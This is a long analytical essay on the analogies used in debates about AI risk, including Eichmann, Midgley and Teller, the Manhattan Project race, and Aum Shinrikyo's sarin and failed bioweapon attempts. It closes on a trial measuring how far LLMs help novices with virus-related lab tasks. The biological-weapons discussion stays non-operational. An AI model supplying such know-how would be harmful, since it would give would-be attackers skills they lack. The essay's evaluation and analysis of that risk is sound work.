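Arendt, a Jewish refugee from Nazi Germany, covered Eichmann's 1961 trial in Jerusalem for *The New Yorker* and published her book about it in 1963. The Jewish Women's Archive article *Hannah Arendt's "Eichmann in Jerusalem" appears in "The New Yorker"* gives the familiar summary that Eichmann was an ordinary man, not a monster, who followed orders and wanted to advance his career. Her phrase "banality of evil" caused an uproar, according to *The Trial of Hannah Arendt* (*Humanities*, 2014). She meant that a man with commonplace motives, who could not imagine anyone else's point of view, had helped carry out enormous crimes. She did not mean that the crimes were ordinary, and she thought Eichmann deserved to hang.

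In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Arendt wrote that Eichmann's was obviously "no case of insane hatred of Jews". She described him as a failed student and bored travelling salesman who joined the SS when an acquaintance suggested it. He had never read *Mein Kampf*. The movement offered him a fresh start, and she thought he might have preferred being hanged as an SS lieutenant colonel to living out his life as a salesman for the Vacuum Oil Company.

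The forum commenter's phrase fits this part of Arendt's account, but she didn't think careerism fully explained Eichmann. In the autumn of 1944 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, decided that Germany was losing and ordered a halt to the killing. An official interested mainly in promotion would have gone along with him. Eichmann obstructed the new policy as far as he thought his immediate superiors would protect him, and when Himmler's order to stop deporting Hungarian Jews arrived, he threatened to appeal to Hitler. His rival Kurt Becher, who had sided with Himmler, got the rank Eichmann had dreamed of. Arendt argued that Eichmann had a perverted conscience, in that he treated Hitler's word as law, admired him without limit, and felt bound to obey him even when it did his career no good.

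David Cesarani pointed out in *Becoming Eichmann* (2006) that Arendt had watched at most four days of Eichmann's testimony, and he argued that antisemitism was a strong motive. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (published in German in 2011) draws on Eichmann's own notes from his years in hiding and on interviews he gave in Argentina to Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. Arendt knew of the interviews, but only parts of them had appeared in print. Stangneth concluded that Eichmann was a committed Nazi who was proud of what he had done and invented the role of faceless bureaucrat for his trial. Christopher Browning, Deborah Lipstadt and Yaacov Lozowick also reject the idea that he was an unthinking functionary.

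Arendt's defenders say that she never denied Eichmann was an antisemite, and that she often reported his account of himself with heavy irony. They have a point, since she called bragging one of his cardinal vices and recorded many of his lies. One was that he spoke fluent Hebrew and Yiddish, so it is odd that the forum commenter quoted the historian Barbara Tuchman, who cited his study of those languages as proof of his zeal. But Arendt did explicitly rule out fanatical antisemitism, and Stangneth and Cesarani dispute that judgment.

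The comment that contained the hint also cited Stangneth, Browning, Cesarani and Lipstadt to show that Eichmann was a zealot. But if Stangneth is right, Eichmann wanted the deaths he worked towards, so he doesn't resemble ambitious engineers. If Arendt is right that he was a thoughtless careerist, some of the resemblance survives, but it would apply equally to careless people in banking or the chemical industry. The commenter could reply that thoughtless careerism is dangerous whether or not Eichmann was an example of it. That's true, but the argument then doesn't need Eichmann, and naming him only adds an accusation.

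Arendt's book describes a way of losing doubts that would be worth looking for in an AI company. In January 1942 Eichmann took the minutes at the Wannsee Conference, where senior officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. He said that he had still had some doubts about a violent solution, but when he saw the country's most respected civil servants competing to take the lead, he felt free of all guilt because it was not his place to judge. A junior researcher with doubts might also stop worrying because eminent people have decided to proceed. Even this comparison fails when it comes to what those people decided, since the officials at Wannsee planned to kill and the heads of AI companies say they hope nobody will die. But an employee can still use it to check whether their doubts went away because of an argument or because of the people around them.

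### Midgley and Teller as substitutes

A commenter who thought Eichmann a poor choice suggested two other men as comparisons if AI turns out to do more harm than good. One was Thomas Midgley, the American engineer who introduced lead into petrol in the 1920s and who, the commenter wrote, insisted that it couldn't be dangerous even when people showed him evidence. The other was Teller, who seemed to the commenter to be fascinated by the engineering problem of building ever larger hydrogen bombs. The commenter wrote that both could arguably count as evil, but that they are closer to the psychology of people at AI companies, and that naming them doesn't start the kind of quarrel that Godwin's law describes.

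Both are better comparisons than Eichmann. Midgley made a useful product, sold it widely and poisoned people he had no wish to hurt, so comparing researchers to him does not imply that they intend to kill. The comparison fits developers who dismiss the danger, but it fits Barak and the Anthropic employee poorly, because they openly say the danger is real. Teller fits them somewhat better, since he knew what his bombs could do and thought he had good reasons to build them. However, a hydrogen bomb is designed to destroy, whereas an AI model would do so only if something went wrong. No country has ever used a hydrogen bomb in war, so the catastrophe Teller's critics feared has not happened. He is therefore an example of someone who took a terrible risk, which is the charge that critics of AI companies can support.

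### The historians' quarrel over comparison

Barak and the commenter who compared AI staff to Eichmann were repeating an argument that Holocaust scholars had been having for years. Edna Friedberg, a historian at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, argued against such comparisons in *Why Holocaust Analogies Are Dangerous* (2018). She complains that Americans of every political persuasion use the Nazis to attack their opponents. Some conservative commentators had likened students campaigning for gun control to the Hitler Youth, and critics of the government had likened the separation of migrant families to Nazi policy.

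She gives several reasons for stopping. For survivors, the events are their own family history, not material for winning an argument. A simple tale of good and evil also hides the ordinary human choices that made genocide possible, which people most need to study. Careless analogies also "shut down productive, thoughtful discourse".

The following year the museum took a harder line. In June 2019 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called the detention centres on the Mexican border concentration camps and used the phrase "Never Again". According to JTA's *US Holocaust Museum rejects all ‘analogies between the Holocaust and other events’*, the museum spoke out because a historian with ties to it had joined the debate. It rejected analogies between the Holocaust and any other events, "whether historical or contemporary", in a statement reproduced in Religion News Service's *Thou shalt not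 compare historical horrors?* (2019). Friedberg had objected mainly to careless comparisons, but the museum now rejected careful ones as well.

Hundreds of scholars asked the museum to retract its position. *An Open Letter to the Director of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum*, published in The New York Review of Books, calls the position "fundamentally ahistorical" and says it makes learning from the past almost impossible. The scholars argue that Holocaust education exists to alert people to dangerous developments, which requires pointing to similarities. More than 560 had signed the letter by mid-July, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

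Peter Gordon, a Harvard historian who added his name later, set out the philosophical argument in The New York Review of Books. Two events can differ in many ways and still be comparable, since saying that they differ already requires comparing them. If the Holocaust could not be compared to anything, "Never Again" would be an empty phrase, because nothing could count as its happening again. Gordon noted that Friedberg never asks whether some analogies might be careful. A blanket ban can also do harm. *The Pros and Cons of Holocaust Analogies*, an opinion essay, cites the historian Peter Novick on how American Jewish activists and Israeli diplomats in 1989 helped block Congress from recognizing the Armenian genocide, in some cases because they feared that the comparison would dilute the uniqueness of the Holocaust.

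The quarrel continued in January 2026, when the museum rebuked Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota for comparing children who were afraid of immigration officers to Anne Frank. Religion News Service's *Walz's Anne Frank comment shows how Holocaust remembrance has become contentious* (2026) quotes Deborah Lauter, who runs a teacher-training institute, as saying that direct comparisons to the Holocaust distort it. Omer Bartov, a historian of genocide at Brown University, is not fond of Holocaust analogies but found this one reasonable as a warning. Ben Ratskoff of Occidental College asked why anyone would bring schoolchildren to a museum and then tell them they can't use what they learned to understand current events.

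The scholars have the stronger argument on the principle, and the forum commenter took their side. But the scholars were defending "careful and responsible analysis", which a hint in brackets is not. Their standard would require anyone who compares AI staff to Eichmann to say which of his actions the staff are repeating, and to rely on historians' current account of him.

### What the thread suggests about credibility

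Barak's reaction partly supports Friedberg's prediction that careless analogies shut down discussion. Barak already accepted that AI was dangerous, and the comparison did not change that view. But it made him think the people making it were less honest and competent, and it made him less willing to talk to them. This hurts a movement that wants allies inside AI companies.

The Anthropic employee in the thread rejected the Nazi comparison and the word "evil", and said that working at an AI company takes less failure of character than working for a tobacco firm. He was more receptive to a milder charge. When a critic argued that people can be responsible for harm they did not foresee, he conceded that his wording had been sloppy. He agreed that it was very reasonable to accuse staff at major AI companies of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this could be a serious moral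 failing.

These are two men at two companies, though, and only one of them had lost relatives in the Holocaust. Both chose to spend time on a forum full of their critics. Targets of a shaming campaign also have an interest in saying it won't work, whether or not it will. Nobody in the thread reported resigning or turning down a job because of it, but someone who did might not have posted about it.

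Miller could add that he never expected to win over the staff. His plan depends on the wider public, and a thread on a specialist forum cannot show how the public would react. Barak thought the plan would fail with the public too, because radicals often hurt the causes they support. That view is one side of a long dispute about how a movement's extremists affect support for its moderates.

Soares, who could moderate the comments on his own post, tried to bring the discussion back on topic. He thought it was relevant to ask whether people who privately think AI development is evil lack courage if they won't say so, but that asking whether AI staff are evil was sliding into controversy for its own sake. Another commenter agreed that the discussion belonged elsewhere, but pointed out that new comments on LessWrong push a post back into view, so the row might bring Soares's essay more readers.

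## Hitler and the bomb: the argument over who builds AI first

On LessWrong, most Nazi comparisons came from critics of the AI companies, but in September 2026 Liu Shengyu, an engineer at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, made one about a competitor. He wrote on his personal blog that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He added that, to put it dramatically, this would be no less serious than letting Hitler have the atomic bomb before the Allies.

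The remark is one sentence in a long, rather melancholy post by Liu, whose title means roughly "I have to bury my talent in yesterday". 龙's *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏*, on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, reprints the post in full. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes a model run fast on its chips, and had just finished an important one for DeepSeek's V4.1 model. He expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year.

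Liu mentions Anthropic only near the end. He imagines society drifting towards either communism or *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a city dominated by corporations. In the second future, a few technology companies hold most of the resources and only a tiny minority can use the strongest AI. People need that AI to rise, so those at the bottom stay there. Liu asks readers to guess which future would follow if Anthropic had the world's best AI forever. He thinks everyone should have open, cheap access to the most advanced AI, and he says he stays at DeepSeek because it publishes its models.

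NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported a slightly different claim, that Anthropic achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) first would be like a Nazi bomb. AGI means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Liu's complaint is about a company keeping the technology to itself, which could happen no matter who achieved it first. But he contributed to the misreading by writing "before the Allies".

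### How people replied to Liu

The post drew more than 100,000 readers on WeChat and reached the top of the trending list on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes the comments from Chinese technologists as overwhelmingly supportive, with some calling Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human". ChinaTalk's writer finds it abhorrent to compare anyone who has committed no crimes against humanity to Hitler, especially someone like Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, whose mother is Jewish. But the writer guesses that Liu thought the rebuke was fair, given how harshly Amodei talks about the Chinese system.

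DeepSeek neither defended Liu nor asked him to take the post down. The next evening, Liu explained that he had wanted to say goodbye to writing code by hand, not to contrast DeepSeek with Anthropic. He also said that the paragraph about Anthropic was his personal view, not his company's, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议 回应称不代表公司立场* (2026), a report for Chinese readers. That report quotes most of the paragraph but omits the mention of Hitler, which NDTV included in its opening sentence.

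Liu published two days after Amodei had called for AI development to slow down, and many people read the post as an answer, though it does not mention slowing down. ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026) reports that Beijing and the Chinese state press presented proposals to slow down as attempts to contain China. A columnist in DoNews' *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧* credited Liu with a blow against the slowdown, which in the columnist's words protects the leaders and is suicide for those chasing them.

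### Why the bomb is an awkward example for Liu

Liu expects Anthropic to keep its AI closed and expensive. That would support a comparison with a drug company that charges more for a medicine than most patients can afford, but not with Hitler, who would have used the bomb to conquer and kill.

A worse problem is that nobody in the 1940s thought the remedy for a Nazi bomb was to supply cheap bombs to everyone. If advanced AI is like an atomic weapon, publishing it for anyone to download is about the most dangerous thing a company could do with it. If it isn't, the comparison loses most of its force.

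Liu could answer that he fears monopoly, and that several holders of a dangerous technology might restrain one another. Theodore Hall, a physicist on the American bomb project, passed secrets to the Soviet Union as a teenager and explained decades later that he had worried about an American monopoly. But Hall gave the secrets to one government, whereas anyone can download DeepSeek's models, including people whom no rival could deter.

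Liu's reasons for continuing to work fit the history much better. He enjoys optimising kernels the way a gamer enjoys beating a personal record. More importantly, he thinks that if he slacked off, or even sabotaged the work, other companies' models would still improve and replace him, so he has joined what he calls a cruel arms race. People at Anthropic justify their work in much the same way, and Amodei's fear mirrors Liu's. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Amodei as writing that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world". Liu and Amodei each think the technology is safer with their own side, as the Allied physicists did.

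### The race against Germany

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted largely by the Hungarian refugee physicist Leo Szilard. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Roosevelt set up a small advisory committee, but the much larger Manhattan Project began only in 1942, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible.

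Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, had also seen in 1939 that a bomb might be possible. The Independent quotes him recalling that his first reflex was to put it out of his mind, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease". Rotblat (1985) explains in *Leaving the bomb project* that he took up the work after persuading himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using such a weapon. He never imagined that the Allies should use their own bomb, even against Germany.

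Germany was nowhere near a bomb. By 1942 its army had concluded that one would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the remaining researchers never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, calls the Allied fear unfounded, but that judgement relies on hindsight. In 1939 Germany had excellent physicists and a head start, so a government that assumed Germany would fail would have been taking a grave risk. Rotblat recalls in *Joseph Rotblat* that even at Los Alamos he could not be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut.

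It is harder to explain why the Allies carried on. At the end of 1944 Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned the work long before, and he resigned. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. According to The Independent, he had also heard an American general remark that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test followed in July. In August American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although Japan had played no part in Rotblat's reason for joining the project. Estimates of the dead by the end of that year run from about 110,000 to 210,000.

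Rotblat wrote that the colleagues who stayed most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Liu's pleasure in a faster kernel seems similar to the curiosity Rotblat described.

People have drawn at least four policies from these events, and each can point to something that happened.

| Policy | Who favoured it | What supports it | What counts against it |
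|---|---|---|---|
| Build it before the enemy does | Most of the Allied physicists | Nobody could rule out a German bomb in 1939 | Germany had given up by 1942 |
| Stop when the reason for building it has gone | Rotblat | The original reason had gone by late 1944 | The project went on without him |
| Break the monopoly | Hall | No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 | The superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads and came close to using them |
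| Put it under international control | The Danish physicist Niels Bohr and, after Hiroshima, Rotblat | Governments discussed it seriously for several years | They failed to agree |

### A Manhattan Project for AI

People at American AI companies were referring to this history well before Liu did. In 2019 Sam Altman told a *New York Times* reporter that the wartime bomb effort was a project on the scale OpenAI aspired to. He paraphrased its scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, as saying that technology happens because it is possible, and pointed out that they shared a birthday. When another *Times* reporter visited Anthropic in 2023, some employees compared themselves to Oppenheimer, though they were thinking more of the moral burden than of the scale.

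Leopold Aschenbrenner used the comparison to forecast how AI would develop. He had worked on safety at OpenAI, which fired him in the spring of 2024, and that June he published a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AGI was strikingly plausible by 2027, that superintelligence could follow soon after, and that it would give whichever country had it a decisive military advantage. He expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028 through something like the Manhattan Project. Most urgently, he wanted secrecy, because he thought AI companies were practically handing their discoveries to China. He cited Szilard, who had pressed reluctant colleagues not to disclose their measurements of graphite. German physicists made a mistaken measurement of their own, so they gave up on graphite for their reactors and turned to heavy water, which was scarce.

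That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its top recommendation of the year. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI, with long-term contracts for the leading companies. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the Commission had given no good evidence that the Chinese government was in such a race. His objection matters because the Allies found that Germany had not been close to building a bomb. A government can still prudently prepare for a race that it can't yet prove, but a commission that invokes the Manhattan Project ought to say what evidence about the other side would lead it to stop.

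The most direct reply came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that China would respond if the United States tried to build a weapon that could dominate it, and that the attempt might lead to sabotage by China or to war. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his order likened to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But the programme was meant to give scientists at government laboratories better AI tools, and it did not take over the AI companies or set out to build AGI.

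### The 2023 warning in Brussels

The Center for AI Safety's warning of May 2023 mentions nuclear war but not Hitler or a race. Its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ranking dangers together is a much weaker claim than drawing an analogy between them. Pandemics and nuclear war have little in common apart from the number of people they could kill, so readers can't infer from the statement how AI would kill people or what governments should do about it.

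Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, treat her speech as a sign that talk of AI catastrophe is already shaping policy and creating "political lock-in effects". Political scientists usually use "lock-in" to mean that an early choice makes it hard to change course later. The paper's other examples are the appointment of Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who warns of extinction, to help lead work on an EU code of practice; California's failed bill SB 1047; and the ties between the Trump administration and technology investors.

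These examples show that the idea has reached politicians, but not that anyone is locked in. In the same speech, von der Leyen promised to open Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups and proposed a panel of experts for global oversight, like the one on climate change. Bareis and colleagues also say that the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped bring extinction risk to the centre of American policy, which is hard to reconcile with the two men's public statements. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto listed "existential risk" among the ideas of the enemy, and Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

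The claim about lock-in comes from the paper's introduction and is separate from its research, which examines how academics argue for extinction risk. Bareis and colleagues searched two citation databases, found 233 publications and narrowed them to 81 peer-reviewed papers. They conclude that many of these papers make bold claims with little support and pay little attention to who owns AI and how people use it. They want researchers to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on the present conditions it would depend on.

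The Manhattan Project is a better example of lock-in than anything on their list. By the time the original reason for it, the threat of a German bomb, had gone, the government had spent most of two billion dollars and employed well over 100,000 people, and one scientist left on moral grounds. If a speech can cause similar lock-in, it is probably one that persuades a legislature to fund a programme on that scale.

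### What scholars have learned from the bomb

Academics have examined the nuclear comparison in far more detail than engineers or commissioners have. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or regulation. She found them through a keyword search of English-language journals, preprints and policy reports, and by following their references.

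The works she reviews justify the comparison on similar grounds. AI and nuclear technology both grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and matter enormously to rival states. Both could also do harm on a global scale. The differences are at least as large:

- AI is software, which people can copy and hide more easily than uranium.
- It has uses throughout the economy, so most scholars in the review reject the term "arms race" for the competition as a whole.
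- Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on.
- It changes faster than institutions can respond.
- Governments do not agree on how dangerous it is, and there has been no Hiroshima to persuade them.

Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful. It gives researchers a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, and it makes drastic proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once made drastic proposals about the bomb. It can also be instructive where it fails. Scholars who ask whether the International Atomic Energy Agency could be a model for AI find that inspectors can't track software the way they track uranium, so they learn not to start there. Several of them suggest tracking advanced chips instead, which are physical objects that few companies can make. That parallel is also imperfect, because chips give off no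 radiation and controlling them can't undo the release of a trained model that a company has already published.

Her selection of works favours this conclusion. She included only works that make recommendations and engage closely with a nuclear case, which a writer who thinks the comparison is misguided has little reason to do. So the review shows what the comparison can do for people who work with it carefully, but not that it usually helps. A politician who mentions the Manhattan Project in a speech is unlikely to add Hatz's list of differences.

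Her best example of a useful failure is the Baruch Plan. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were in place, and meanwhile it kept testing them in the Pacific. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the studies Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it fixes one country's lead in place. The DoNews columnist objected to the AI slowdown for the same reason. American officials who want an agreement with China need an answer to this suspicion, even if they think it is unjustified.

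### Which policies the comparison helps and which it hides

The bomb comparison mostly helps people who want to race, because the phrase "before Hitler" already implies who should win. Everyone agrees that if someone had to be first, it had to be the Allies. The details of the history give racers much less support. Toby Ord, another scholar in Hatz's review, points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. He infers that rivals would stay close behind any AI leader, leaving it little time to work on safety before they caught up. That is a problem for Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, since both want a lead partly to use it for safety work. Szilard's campaign for secrecy doesn't settle the matter either, because Katja Grace, who studied it in detail, judged its success limited or ambiguous.

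An engineer whose rebuttal to Amodei circulated in China in early 2025 argues in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* that AI is not like nuclear weapons, "where one country can block development", and that export controls will therefore fail. He may be right about export controls, but no country could block nuclear weapons in the 1940s either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans.

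Rotblat's example gets less attention than it deserves. He had a specific reason for taking part, knew what would make it lapse, and left when it did. An AI company that says it must stay ahead of a less careful rival could do the same by stating in advance what it would need to learn about that rival before slowing down. It would also have better information than he did, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test them, while the Allies had to wait for their armies to reach German laboratories.

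The comparison most obscures the danger that does not depend on who builds AI first. An atomic bomb does what its owner wants, so it mattered a great deal whether Hitler had one. The extinction argument is about AI that does not do what its owner wants, and if that argument is right, such an AI would kill everyone, including whoever built it.

The Manhattan Project did face one such danger. In 1942 its physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. Arthur Compton, who ran part of the project, told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have accepted Nazi slavery rather than take that chance. By her account, he would have stopped work if the odds had come out above about three in a million. Compton was recalling events from 17 years earlier, and Hans Bethe, who did the early calculations, said that ignition had never been a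 real possibility. Still, Compton was describing a race against Hitler. Hubinger's estimate for AI, more than one in ten, is over 30,000 times higher than Compton's limit. Anyone who cites the Manhattan Project as a reason to race should explain why a risk of that size is acceptable now, against rivals other than Hitler.

The comparison also draws attention away from nuclear power, where the lessons are duller but probably easier to use. Some of the works Hatz reviews draw on reactor regulation to recommend that AI developers should have to show that certain risks are below a fixed limit, that an independent regulator should check, and that companies should report accidents and near misses. Others cover nuclear liability law, which settles in advance who pays after a disaster. A government could adopt any of these rules without deciding whether Anthropic or DeepSeek should be first.

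## Aum Shinrikyo and the fear of terrorists using AI

Some people fear that AI could let a small group kill on a scale that used to take a state. Physicists in the 1940s had a different worry: only a government could build an atomic bomb, and they feared which one would do it first. People who fear small groups using AI usually point to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. They are comparing the sect to a future group that also wants to kill and has a capable AI model to help, not to anyone in the AI industry.

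### What Aum wanted and what it managed

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) gives the fullest account of the sect's weapons. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, interviewed members held in a Tokyo detention centre, including some who had been sentenced to death.

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that opened in 1984. Its founder, who took the name Shoko Asahara, first told his followers that they could prevent the end of the world, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The sect had about 4,000 members at the end of 1989. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that by 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan and was spending millions of dollars on weapons.

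In 1990 Asahara and other members stood for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara won 1,783 votes out of roughly half a million. According to the study's second edition (2012), the defeat hardened his belief that ordinary people were not worth saving. By then his inner circle had already strangled a member who wanted to leave and murdered a lawyer, his wife and their one-year-old son. When the leaders moved from ordinary weapons to germs and chemicals, nobody openly objected.

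Aum's biological weapons seem to have hurt no one. In 1990 members sprayed what they believed was a deadly poison from trucks near the parliament, an airport and two American naval bases, and the authorities did not notice. One man fell into a vat of it and nearly drowned, but he didn't get ill. According to Bleek, Asahara concluded from these failures that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

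The chemical weapons did kill people. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news summary on the website of the think tank that published Danzig's study, counts 20 dead in two sarin attacks, one in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and the other on the subway. For the subway attack alone, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* gives 12 dead, Danzig and colleagues give 13, and recent accounts give 14 because one woman died of her injuries 25 years later. About 6,000 people sought treatment. The attacks were horrifying, but they killed only a tiny fraction of the number of people Asahara had wanted to kill.

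Danzig and colleagues attribute much of the failure in biology to the lack of practical laboratory skill of Seiichi Endo, who ran that programme and had trained in a different branch of the subject. The sect's organisation also hurt its work. A small group of leaders did nearly everything themselves, which protected secrecy but excluded people who might have had more expertise. They also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The police were remarkably lax, but even their occasional attention led the sect to suspend its weapons work several times.

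### From Aum to AI

Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a long version of the argument on 26 January 2026, in an essay that Fortune (2026) puts at 20,000 words. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, borrows its central idea from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote 25 years earlier that causing destruction on a large scale takes both motive and ability. The reasoning runs like this:

1. A few people want to kill as many others as they can.
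2. Hardly any of them have the skill, and this has kept the number of deaths down.
3. Capable AI can supply the skill to anyone who asks.
4. So more people will try, and more of them will succeed.
5. So expected deaths rise.

Expected deaths are *n* × *p* × *D*, where *n* is the number of groups that make an attempt, *p* is each group's probability of success, and *D* is the number of people a success kills. AI could raise any of the three. Amodei writes mostly about *n* and *p*. He thinks ability and motive rarely go together now, because someone able to cause a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" has the motive but lacks the discipline and the knowledge, and AI would provide the knowledge. Amodei also describes how *D* could rise if a far more capable AI helped someone create a new kind of organism, which in the worst case could destroy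 all life on earth.

Aum is good evidence for the first step, since it was a rich, educated and patient group that spent years trying to kill strangers in large numbers. Gizmodo mocked Amodei's "vivid imagination" in this part of the essay, which was an odd target because Aum's attacks happened.

The sect fits the third step less easily. Amodei worries that AI will make everyone the equal of a virologist with a PhD, but Aum had Endo, who had graduate training in virology as well as money, buildings and helpers, and he still failed. In a footnote, Amodei mistakenly calls Endo the sect's leader and says that even he lacked the expertise and resources, but that the bar is now much lower. If so, AI has to give people something Endo did not have. Amodei says it could guide them through a long process over weeks or months and help when something went wrong, much as technical support helps people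 with computers they don't understand.

Aum is also weak evidence about loners, since it had thousands of members. For loners, Amodei relies on other cases, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. But Kaczynski was a brilliant mathematician, so his case illustrates how dangerous a skilled loner can be. The argument has to establish how dangerous an unskilled loner would be with an AI model's help.

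### Bill Gates and a billion deaths

Bill Gates expressed the same fear in September 2026, when he told NBC's *Meet the Press* that AI is "certainly powerful enough" to drive events that kill a billion people (Scribner, 2026). Scribner's article, *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, opens with the claim that Gates can see a future in which AI wipes out humanity, but his own words are more limited. He said it was "pretty hard to get to 100%", and that there had never been a weapon as powerful as people with ill intent using the latest AI tools.

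Gates had already called a bioterrorism weapon designed with open source AI an even greater risk than a natural pandemic in his annual letter that January (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Bill Gates Raises Alarm Over AI's Potential Role In Bioterrorism*).

A billion people are about one in eight of those alive, and 50 million times as many as Aum killed with sarin. Nothing in Aum's history supports a figure that large, so it has to come from what a contagious disease might do. Gates did not say how likely he thought it was. Israel National News' *Bill Gates warns AI could trigger events leading to 1 billion deaths* points out that he was describing the possible scale of a disaster, not predicting one. That's a fair reading, but such a large number tends to distract people from how likely the disaster is. David Linthicum, a technologist interviewed in Tom's Guide's *Bill Gates warned everyone that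 AI could cause a billion deaths*, called the leap from the idea to an actual disaster "huge and highly unlikely".

Gates's proposals are modest compared with his warning of a billion deaths. According to IBTimes Australia's *Bill Gates Warns Rogue Actors With AI Could Drive a Billion Deaths*, he wants federal law to require safeguards and to have someone monitor and record what any sophisticated model does, but he would not ask for a freeze on development. He also expects China to want similar rules, because neither country wants bioterrorism. Amodei, who is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, makes an exception for biological weapons for the same reason.

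### The trial of 153 novices

The third step of the argument from Aum can be tested by experiment, unlike the claim that Anthropic resembles Hitler. If AI supplies skill, beginners with access to AI should get further in a laboratory than beginners without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this on 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Of these, 76 chosen at random could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests about biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone and without instruction on five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know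 which group they came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The one-person difference could easily be chance (P = 0.759), and it is the opposite of what we would expect if AI helped.

The secondary results favoured AI more. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Among people who came to nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them the AI group had the higher completion rate.

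Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the evidence from all the tasks after the trial. They estimate that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. But the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut that chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

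The trial does not rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish the central tasks. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also had just four hours of training in how to use AI, and more practised users might have got more help from it. In other ways, the trial was easier than a terrorist's project would be, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to join the tasks into a single project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for part of the work but had no authority over the design.

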